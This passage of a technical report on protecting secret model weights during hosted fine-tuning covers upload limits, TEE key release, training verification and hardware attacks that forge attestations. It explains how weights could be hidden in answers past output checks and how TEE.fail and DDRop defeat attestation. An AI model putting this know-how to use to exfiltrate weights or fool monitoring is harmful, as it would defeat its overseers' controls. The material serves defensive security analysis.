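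Training calls could reopen part of this route. A call that returns the log probability of a target token lets the customer choose the target, so the customer could submit one prompt many times with different targets and collect the scores one at a time. Carlini and colleagues showed that scores for slightly more tokens than the width are enough. For a width of 4,096, the customer would need about 17 million values, from roughly 4,100 prompts with 4,100 targets each. That pattern should stand out in the host's logs. Withholding log probabilities would stop the attack but would also rule out most custom loss functions.

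Anyone who downloads an adapter can read the width from the file, without any queries. The adapter's A matrix has one column for each input to the layer it modifies, and its B matrix has one row for each output. An owner who wants to keep the architecture secret must keep adapters on the host, as Fireworks does with tuned versions of Qwen 3.7 Plus.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Training calls do not restrict an intruder who has taken over the host. A cap on outgoing data would still slow the theft of the weights, however the intruder got in. RAND put this cap at SL4, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* also proposes it.

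The table shows how long a thief would need to send out a one-terabyte model. The first two columns of times assume the thief can use the entire daily limit. The last two assume checks on outgoing text leave only 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data.

| Daily limit | Full weights | Compressed 16-fold | Full weights, with checks | Compressed 16-fold, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 200 days | 12.5 days |
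| 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours | 5.5 years | 125 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 6 days | 55 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 GB | 2.7 years | 63 days | 548 years | 34 years |

The compression figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model more heavily than a company that needs to run it immediately, because the thief can repair the damage later. Brown and colleagues compressed a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion weights 16-fold, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. It lost only 1.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed less severely but repaired with far less training, scored just 48.5%. They found signs that larger models may be easier to compress, but did not demonstrate a working copy of a very large model compressed 16-fold.

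*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for how much stolen data could get past output checks. A thief who controls the server can hide weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing between plausible words according to a code. To catch this, a separate trusted server repeats the computation with the same random seed and compares the tokens. Honest answers match except for small rounding differences, which leave the thief very little room to hide data. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the information sent out could carry stolen data. A thief who needs 200 days may also find the model out of date by the time the copy is complete.

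The lowest practical limit depends on how much data customers need to receive. In the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the proposal's author thought it reasonably likely that a developer's normal output would be similar in size to the weights of its best model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing answers before sending them, because text generally compresses much more than weights do. The host could then set a lower limit without sending customers less text.

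A training service could probably work under a much stricter limit than a public chatbot. The log probabilities for Northwind's job take up less than a megabyte, so a limit of one gigabyte a day would allow about a thousand such jobs, but only 28 downloads of a 35-megabyte adapter. Adapters are also harder to check than text, because a thief could hide pieces of the base model among an adapter's numbers, and the host might have to repeat the whole training job to notice.

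Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It explained that its security systems could use unusual traffic to detect and block an attempted theft of model weights. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits in the announcement, but said it expects them eventually to be low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn where its outgoing data went, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

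Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into the hardware at the edge of each weight enclave and move anything larger on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the machines must exchange large updates, and they have asked developers for workarounds.

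## Keys released only to verified hardware

Training calls hide the weights from customers and researchers, but the host still holds a readable copy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can largely hide the weights from the host too, if a key service releases the decryption key only to a program the owner has approved.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic developed this design in 2025 for models in ordinary use and excluded fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs the same protocol with several additions, because a training job writes files as well as reading them and produces a new model that contains secrets from both the owner and the customer.

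### How the program gets the key

The owner and the host first agree on a program that will load and run the model. The build tools compute its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the program and the software it runs on. Changing a single character of the code produces a different hash. The key release then takes seven steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, and the key service encrypts ("wraps") that key with a master key, as KMS does on Bedrock. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
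2. The host starts the program in a TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in the TEE.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key.
5. The program sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. If both are in order, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
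7. The program opens the reply with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The fresh key pair is necessary because the host carries all of these messages. Without it, a host that broke into the connection could forward a genuine attestation and take the data key from the reply. The key pair prevents the host from decrypting the reply, even if the host copies it.

The weights also have to get from the processor to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server on which an Intel processor and NVIDIA's B200 GPUs each provide a TEE and encrypt the traffic between them. The key service then needs evidence from the processor about the software and from each GPU about its own state.

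An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Approved code could still write the weights to a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code. They also want proof that the finished program matches the source, since whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in the source. The cleanest proof is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. This is easier if the program is small. The same program can serve many models, because it contains no secrets and receives the weights and architecture only when it runs.

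The owner also has to keep the list of approved programs up to date. If the owner finds a flaw in version 3 and releases version 4, the host can still start version 3, which will produce a valid attestation. An attacker could then exploit the flaw to read the weights, so the owner has to remove version 3 from the list. The owner must also never approve a program running in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect it.

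### Three places for the key service

The simplest option is the host's own cloud key service, in an account that belongs to the model owner. Some of these services can already check attestations. But anyone who can edit the service's policy can get around the TEE without compromising it. For example, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at the model owner could find the encrypted weights in storage, change the policy to allow decryption from an ordinary account, and ask the service to unwrap the data key.

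The host could also edit the key-release policy, since it runs the key service. That would defeat a design meant to keep the weights from the host. The owner can't forbid all policy edits, because every update to the approved program changes its measurement, and the policy must be edited to match. Requiring two people to approve each edit would stop an attacker with one stolen account, but not a dishonest host.

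The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, outside the host's control. An intruder in the cloud account then cannot change the policy. However, the owner has to do the difficult engineering of protecting the master key, securing a connection over an outside network and writing code that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that code could let a fake attestation through. The owner's administrators also remain a risk because they can edit the list.

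The third option is to put the key service inside the TEE. The master key is created there and never leaves, and the release rule becomes part of the measured code, so no administrator can change it unnoticed. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some TEEs have no lasting storage of their own, so the service has to keep the key in memory and stay running. A crash could leave the owner with encrypted files that nobody can open.

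For a commercial fine-tuning service, running the key service on the owner's machine is probably the best compromise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a program has to decrypt the weights. This suits fine-tuning better than a chatbot because a training job needs the key only when it starts or restarts after a crash, while a busy chatbot may need it all day to start new copies of the model.

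### NVIDIA's division of trust

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for developers who want to sell secret models to companies that insist on using infrastructure they control. It follows the same protocol, in which the model arrives encrypted and a key-release service checks the attestation before the program can read the model. Here the customer may also be the host, which would give it the best opportunity to steal the weights.

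NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party may be relied on to do and what it must not be able to reach. These are the main entries:

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved program and protect the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Data owner | Decide which data may enter and what the service may log | Readable weights or model keys |
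| Platform operator | Keep the machines running and launch the program properly | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Implement and patch the protection | Model keys in live use, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Apply the release policy and keep an audit trail | Administering the host, by default |

The platform operator loses the most power compared with an ordinary cloud. Its administrators can still switch the machine off or refuse to start a job, but they cannot read the memory with their usual tools. The key-release authority gains the power they lose, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the architecture gives no protection if someone compromises that authority's administrators. The architecture also does not cover side channels (clues, such as timing, that leak from a running chip), physical attacks,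 flaws in the approved program, or a malicious program from the model provider.

That last exclusion matters to any customer with sensitive data. NVIDIA says the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules, though it says high-assurance deployments may need a source review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are stricter, and they are right to be for medical records. A signature identifies who made the program and a measurement shows that it hasn't changed, but only an inspection can show that it doesn't copy patient notes.

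The host also needs protection, because the sealed program it runs might attack its systems. The design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* runs each workload in its own small virtual machine, so that workloads don't share the host's operating system kernel.

### Release conditions and revocation

An owner with dozens of customers needs a standard way to write down its conditions. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, proposed one called the Weight Custody Manifest, a signed set of conditions that goes with the encrypted model. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the format ties each key release to one particular running program.

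Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the check. The program asks a key broker for a challenge, a random value that the broker accepts only once. The processor (and the GPU, if the manifest requires it) binds the challenge to the program's measurement and a fresh public key. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates behind them are valid and unrevoked, and that the evidence is recent. The challenge prevents a host from reusing an old attestation, such as one recorded before the owner changed the conditions.

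The owner can also withdraw access later. For future jobs, the broker just stops releasing the key. A program that is already running is harder to stop because it has the key in memory. For withdrawal to work there, the approved program would have to request renewed permission from the broker every hour or so and erase the weights if permission doesn't arrive. Otherwise, the host could keep a revoked model running by unplugging the network cable. With this design, a fault at the owner's broker would also stop every honest customer's job.

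OPAQUE published the specification with a software kit and 91 tests, all of which pass. The tests check the protocol's logic using made-up certificates, but they do not cover the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so it does not use a TEE. Passing the tests shows that the code follows the specification, but it does not show whether a particular server can protect a model.

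OPAQUE reports better evidence from its own trials, which ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. An owner would still have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use. Neither kind of test addresses an attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip and uses it to produce valid signatures for a TEE that doesn't exist. Researchers have carried out physical attacks of this kind.

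### A hospital tunes a secret model

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a developer's secret model on 20,000 patient notes, using a cloud company's GPUs. The model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The developer won't show the weights to the hospital or the cloud company, and the hospital won't show its notes to the developer or the cloud company.

The closest existing product is FLARE, NVIDIA's software for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a version, still in technical preview, that locks a developer's model and training code inside a confidential virtual machine at the data owner's site. The virtual machine disables logins, closes all but essential network ports and runs only training code that the parties approved in advance. The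 hospital could use the same approach on rented machines, but the parties would have to settle several questions that don't arise when a model only answers prompts.

The hospital needs the same protection for its notes as the developer has for its weights. It can encrypt the notes and run its own key service, which releases the decryption key only to the same measured program. The program presents its attestation to both services and can start training once it has both keys. Neither side has to trust the other's key service, but both have to inspect the program.

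**Custom code.** The hospital needs only the approved program to tune the model on its notes. If it also wants to use its own loss function, or its own code to score the model's answers, the developer would have to review that code before it could run beside the weights. The hospital could avoid the review by running the code on its own computers and sending training calls like Tinker's to the TEE.

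**Harmful tuning.** The developer can't inspect the hospital's notes for signs of misuse, but it can build an audit into the approved program. The audit would examine the notes and question the tuned model inside the TEE, and report only a score to the developer. The developer could then check a whole job, as Egler and colleagues recommend, without reading any patient's record. A false alarm would be hard to resolve, though, because the developer couldn't look at the examples that caused it.

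**Gradients and optimiser state.** Besides the weights, training keeps in memory a gradient for every weight it trains. AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), adds two more values per weight. At two bytes per value, full fine-tuning of the hospital's model needs 140 gigabytes for the weights, 140 for the gradients and 280 for the optimiser state, a total of 560 gigabytes before activations. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the job needs at least four. All of this data has to stay inside the TEE, because gradients carry information about the notes and the optimiser state is a running average of gradients.

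With LoRA, the same job might fit on one B200. The frozen weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves about 40 for the adapter, its gradients and the activations.

When a job runs on several GPUs, they constantly send activations or gradients over the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their design. B200 chips can encrypt this traffic themselves. The developer's key service should require a valid attestation from every GPU in the job, because a single unprotected one would receive a share of the weights.

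NVIDIA warns that checkpoints on the host's disk may be readable from outside the TEE, even if the memory is protected. The program must therefore encrypt each checkpoint before writing it. After a crash, a new copy of the program must prove itself to both key services again before it can open the checkpoint and continue. The host could also return an old checkpoint instead of the latest one. The old file would still decrypt correctly, so the program needs a record of the latest file's hash somewhere the host can't change it, such as in one of the key services.

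Before training starts, the parties have to decide who may decrypt the tuned model, since the program must encrypt it as soon as it is finished. The keys are easy to divide after LoRA training. The hospital keeps the key to the adapter, which may have memorised parts of its notes, and the developer keeps the key to the base model. An approved program needs both keys to run the tuned model.

Full fine-tuning produces a single file, so the parties can't divide it this way. The program can instead encrypt the file with a key k and split k into two shares, k₁ and k₂, such that k = k₁ ⊕ k₂, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The developer's key service holds k₁ and the hospital's holds k₂. Neither share alone reveals anything about k. Each service releases its share only to an approved program that runs the model and has no function for exporting it.

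Under this rule, either party can shut the model down. The developer can withdraw its half if the hospital breaks the licence, and the hospital can withdraw its half if it no longer wants a model trained on its patients' data to exist. On Bedrock, only the customer and AWS can shut down a custom model, so a third-party developer has no such control. If doctors come to rely on the model, a shutdown by the developer becomes a serious risk for the hospital, so the hospital's contract should limit the developer's reasons for withdrawing and require notice.

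### The slowdown on one GPU

One drawback of these protections for the hospital is lost speed, and the size of the loss depends mainly on whether the job fits on one GPU. The evidence for one GPU comes from inference. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on an H100. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39% with standard software but under 1% with patched software, on a different model.

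Most of the larger loss came from copying each new token back to the CPU as the model generated text, because in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for each copy. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the model has to generate answers for scoring, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, because the model only processes finished examples.

A smaller slowdown affects every kind of job. Sending each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. If a training step sends 5,000 commands and takes two seconds, this adds about 0.06 seconds, or 3%. Calculation on the GPU ran at nearly full speed. Fine-tuning on one GPU should therefore be only a few per cent slower, though this estimate is based on tests of inference, not training.

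Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools, because they could leak the contents of protected memory. Engineers diagnosing slow training have to rely on what they can observe externally, as customers of Tinker and SageMaker already do.

### The slowdown on several GPUs

Early results for training across several GPUs in TEEs were discouraging. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. After each step, the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces of them around a ring. This takes 2(n − 1) rounds for n GPUs, or six rounds for four GPUs and 14 for eight. In a TEE, every round also requires the sender to encrypt each piece and the receiver to decrypt and check it.

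With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest slowdown in the study. The software normally sends gradients in many small batches during the backward pass to hide the delay, but encrypting each batch separately took far more time than this saved. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about three times. Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption between GPUs after checking their method against one real H100, so these figures are closer to forecasts than measurements.

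Asad and Grunseid later measured training on eight real B200s, with in-house models of 41 and roughly 43 billion weights. They compared runs with confidential mode off and on, keeping everything else the same.

| Model and number format | Normal step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Standard model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
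| Mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. In all three cases, the loss came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs, which slowed the links by roughly 10% to 18%. The 8-bit format, meant to save time, was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, and it lost more speed when protection was on.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in good results, but they also report their unfavourable figures. They split each model across the GPUs, whereas Lee and colleagues gave each GPU a full copy, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. The B200 results are still the better guide to current hardware. With 13% added to its running time, a ten-hour job takes about 11 hours and 20 minutes, which a hospital could easily accept.

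Confidential mode is likely to make training across several machines much slower, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure this. It blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Each GPU's encrypted connection to its processor carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. If eight GPUs shared the transfer, sending 140 gigabytes of gradients to another machine would take at least 1.75 seconds in every training step. Sending 35 megabytes of adapter gradients would take a few thousandths of a second, so LoRA could make secret training on many machines practical, provided that each machine can hold the whole base model.

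A planned hardware standard called TDISP would let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the B200 server did not yet support it. Cloud companies are still adding the basic protection. In October 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, announced that customers could keep their own encryption keys and require an attestation before releasing secrets. It said only that it intends to protect data in use across processors, GPUs and the links between them, starting with selected machines that use NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips.

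### Checking that the training took place

A hospital that uses attested GPUs knows which program trained its model, unlike a customer of an ordinary managed service. The provider of an ordinary service could run one pass over the data and bill for three, start from a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or let a dishonest employee insert a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The customer doesn't have the weights, so it can't inspect them for signs of any of this.

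*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check the work afterwards. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and keeps records during the job. AFTUNE divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. For each block, the provider saves the activations and gradients that cross its edges, along with checkpoints of the weights and optimiser state, and sends the customer a hash of each. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights, but they prevent the provider from changing its records later.

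When training ends, the customer picks some blocks at random. A program in a processor's TEE loads the records for each block, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. It can read the weights for the layers in that block but tells the customer only whether the block passed. The provider has to commit to its records before it knows which blocks the customer will choose, so it can't do honest work only on those blocks. To tie the records to the correct base model and data, the provider publishes a hash of the base model before any customer signs up, and the customer computes the hash of its own data.

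The costs below are for 2,048 training examples, using blocks of four layers and eight steps and a simple optimiser.

| Model and method | Normal training | With AFTUNE | Storage for records | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 62.8 s | 76.1 s (+21%) | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.1 s | 52.5 s (+16%) | 115 GB | 34 s |
| Qwen3-14B, full | 114.9 s | 134.9 s (+17%) | 206 GB | 78 s |
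| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 79.7 s | 90.1 s (+13%) | 151 GB | 41 s |

With AdamW, the extra time for fully tuning Llama rose from 21% to 33% because the provider has more optimiser state to save and hash. Storage may be the bigger obstacle. If the hospital fully tuned the small Llama model on its 20,000 notes, the records would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the provider would have to keep them until the hospital had finished checking.

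If the provider skips half of the training steps on the Llama model, a customer who checks 5% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of noticing. This means checking about seven blocks, which takes less than six minutes in the TEE, plus up to 15 seconds to prepare each block. Subtle tampering is harder to find. If the provider alters a tenth of the weights during a single step, a customer who checks half of all the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it. Smaller blocks raise the chance to 75% but slow down training.

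AFTUNE does not hide the weights or the customer's data from the host, because the training runs outside the TEE. It suits a provider such as OpenAI, which hosts its own models and so doesn't need to hide them from the host. The provider must still inspect the checking program, because the customer specifies the checks and the program can read parts of the secret model. An honest provider might accept the extra effort and slower training because the records would let it prove that skipped work did not cause a model's disappointing results.

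## TEE.fail: forging the hardware's proof

A key service accepts an attestation because only a genuine processor should be able to sign it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel server, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer appear to be a protected one and obtain the decryption key for a secret model.

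### What the researchers broke

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Of the TEEs these companies offer, Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The researchers put a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing through. They also controlled the server's operating system. A remote hacker might gain control of the operating system but could not install the interposer.

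Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

| Technology | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestations, then signed false ones |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine, despite a newer AMD defence called ciphertext hiding |
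| NVIDIA confidential computing | Presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran AI workloads without protection |

The Intel result is the most serious for model owners, because the stolen key works for any program on any computer. The researchers achieved the NVIDIA result without breaking the GPU's own protection. A GPU's attestation shows only that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, so the key service relies on the processor's TEE to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a genuine GPU's attestation even though that GPU was not doing the work.

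Two attacks on older DDR4 memory came shortly before TEE.fail. In WireTap, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers recorded encrypted memory and recovered an SGX attestation key. In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham redirected memory addresses. According to Keysight (2025), this let them read and change SGX memory and falsify AMD attestations. TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, so buying newer machines no longer protected against this kind of attack.

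### Why encrypted memory gives secrets away

The weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice under the same key, the encrypted result is the same both times.

Suppose a program clears a memory cell to 0 and then writes the four digits of a secret, 1101, to that cell one after another. The processor turns 0 into 83 and 1 into 27. An observer sees only the encrypted values:

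| | Clearing | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deterministic encryption | 83 | 27 | 27 | 83 | 27 |
| Encryption with fresh randomness | 83 | 51 | 09 | 66 | 38 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can tell that digits 1, 2 and 4 are the same. If they also know that the program always starts by clearing the cell, they can infer that 83 means 0 and read the whole secret without the encryption key. Using fresh randomness for each encryption removes the repetitions.

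Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so nobody could list all 2¹²⁸ possible values. But the software that signs Intel's attestations repeatedly picks entries from a short table, using a secret one-time number to choose them. Someone who recognises the encrypted entries can work out that number and use it to calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

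Chip makers accepted this weakness to protect more memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, varied the encryption with every write but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte.

### From a forged attestation to the weights

The developer in the previous section runs a key service that releases a model's decryption key after checking an attestation. A thief with a stolen Intel key can forge an attestation containing the approved training program's measurement, which the thief can copy, and a public key the thief has just created. The key service finds a valid signature, an approved measurement and a certificate that leads back to Intel, so it encrypts the decryption key with the thief's public key and sends it to the thief. The thief then decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer.

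The key service can't distinguish a forged attestation from a genuine one because a signature shows only that the sender has the signing key, and its design relies on that key never having left the chip. A one-time challenge, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, doesn't help, because the thief can sign a new attestation in response to it. Inspecting the approved program's source code doesn't help either, because the thief never has to run that program.

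The thief also needs the encrypted weights. An outsider would have to steal them separately, but a dishonest host or a customer running the model on its own servers already has them.

Better protection for the attestation key would not be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key. They took a private key from a protected program on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, without forging an attestation. A developer that uses one data key for every copy of its model runs a similar risk, since the least secure machine could expose every copy.

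### The makers' reply, tested in a guarded data centre

Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel had described these limits as early as 2021, so it can fairly say it never promised broader protection.

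Some companies that use TEEs have given the impression that TEEs protect against physical attacks. Wombatech (2025) lists several examples, including an Anthropic post about protecting chats, which stated that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Intel (2026) is more precise, and its table of security properties lists only "partial" confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against someone who replays old memory contents.

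The makers' position is reasonable for a well-guarded data centre. Most of the host's administrators work remotely, and a TEE still protects the weights from them. The model owner has to trust the supply chain and the smaller group who can open the racks, and accept that a government could compel the host to allow access.

However, the attack can take place outside the data centre. An administrator could copy the encrypted weights from the host's storage, extract an attestation key from a second-hand server at home, and send a forged attestation to the key service through the host's network. The service would receive a genuine Intel certificate, which doesn't show where the processor is. The data centre's guards therefore protect the weights only if the key service also checks that the request comes from a processor inside the building.

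### When the customer owns the server

Physical attacks are much harder to dismiss when the server belongs to the customer. The customer already has the encrypted weights, and it can open the server, spend weeks on the attack and try again if something goes wrong. NVIDIA's reference architecture is meant for this setting, yet it also excludes physical attacks.

The amateurs at the bottom of RAND's scale could afford the equipment, but the attack takes far more skill than RAND expects of them.

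In this setting, a TEE protects the weights from outside hackers and most of the customer's staff, but not from a customer that decides to steal them. A hospital has good reasons not to try, including its contract and reputation, but a competitor of the developer may have less to lose. A developer should therefore keep its most valuable models off customers' premises, or use the TEE to back up a contract with a customer it already trusts.

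### Attacks since TEE.fail

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) presented an attack on DDR5 memory that uses $159 worth of parts. TEE.fail only observed memory, but DDRop discards chosen writes, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else through software.

On Intel TDX, the researchers gave a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed an attestation containing the false measurement. No signing key has to leave the chip, so this attack would work even if the key service accepted only processors in a particular building. The researchers could also read another virtual machine's memory in TDX's default mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's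 SEV-SNP was more limited and that both companies again called the attack out of scope.

Other attacks in 2026 required no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious host could interfere with the start-up of AMD's SEV-SNP protection, read protected memory and forge attestations. AMD treated this as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a different way to achieve much the same result.

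*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from that secret, so an attacker could presumably sign for newer firmware too, and an update may not be enough to counter the attack. For model owners, these results challenge hosted fine-tuning more directly than TEE.fail did, because physical security doesn't stop the company that runs the servers from using a software attack.

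### Proving whose machine it is

The most practical response so far is to check which machine is requesting the key. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation can sign a statement that it manages the processor with that identifier, and the key service can refuse requests from processors without such a statement. An attestation forged with a signing key taken from a server in someone's home would fail this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the signing key to that server's identifier.

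Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a version for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and compares it with the alternatives:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or another organisation the verifier trusts | Intel only |
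| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype, tested only in emulation for Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | Relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks before registration |

TEE Anchor added about five milliseconds to each check on Intel machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposed Data Center Execution Assurance, which by Sakurai's account needs 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's part. Neither delay matters much for a fine-tuning job that runs for hours. The extra component is a bigger concern, because attackers can look for flaws in it too.

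The same check may help protect the connection between a customer and a TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that attackers could redirect such connections to a compromised machine, and that none of seven methods for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. Sakurai argues that proof of ownership would limit connections to machines that attackers can't physically reach.

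Ownership statements can go out of date. The default validity in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is five years, although the draft advises shorter periods. A cloud provider could sell a server in that time. A thief could also have extracted the server's key before the provider bought it, a worry Elod raised on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's attestation data before putting it into service.

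None of these schemes protects a model on the customer's premises. There, a valid ownership statement only confirms that the server belongs to the customer, whom the developer wants to keep out. The developer could instead approve individual processors in sealed machines that it supplies and inspects, but it would need a seal that the customer can't break without being detected.

### Changing the hardware

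Adding fresh randomness to memory encryption would stop observers from recognising repeated values, but existing processors can't do this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel ruled out fixing the encryption engine with a microcode update, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Some recent Xeon processors offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which attaches a check value to every 64 bytes of memory and detects many unauthorised changes. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't stop someone from observing repeated values, as in TEE.fail, or from replaying old data. DDRop could still forge a measurement even when the mode was on. The mode also uses memory space otherwise used for error correction.

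Programmers can add randomness themselves by making a program store a secret differently each time it's written, though this uses extra memory. A developer could protect its data keys this way inside the training program, but not Intel's attestation key, which Intel's own software handles.

Tamper detection is also at an early stage. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes devices with a sensor layer that prevents the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes it. AMD plans samples for the second half of 2027, but these are specialised chips, not the server processors that run TEEs. The sensors cover the back of the chip, while an interposer sits between the chip and its memory, so a server would need an enclosure with sensors to detect one.

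### Revoking a stolen key

If an owner learns that someone has stolen a machine's key, it can stop accepting that machine. TEE Anchor lets the organisation that vouched for the machine publish the revocation without waiting for Intel or AMD. But the theft is hard to discover, since the compromised Intel machine in TEE.fail still had fully trusted status.

A training job needs its key only when it starts or restarts, so the developer can check each key request against its schedule of jobs and refuse any that doesn't match. That would stop a thief who requests the key for a model nobody is training, but not a customer who forges the attestation for a job it has booked.

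## Offsite-tuning and encrypted training

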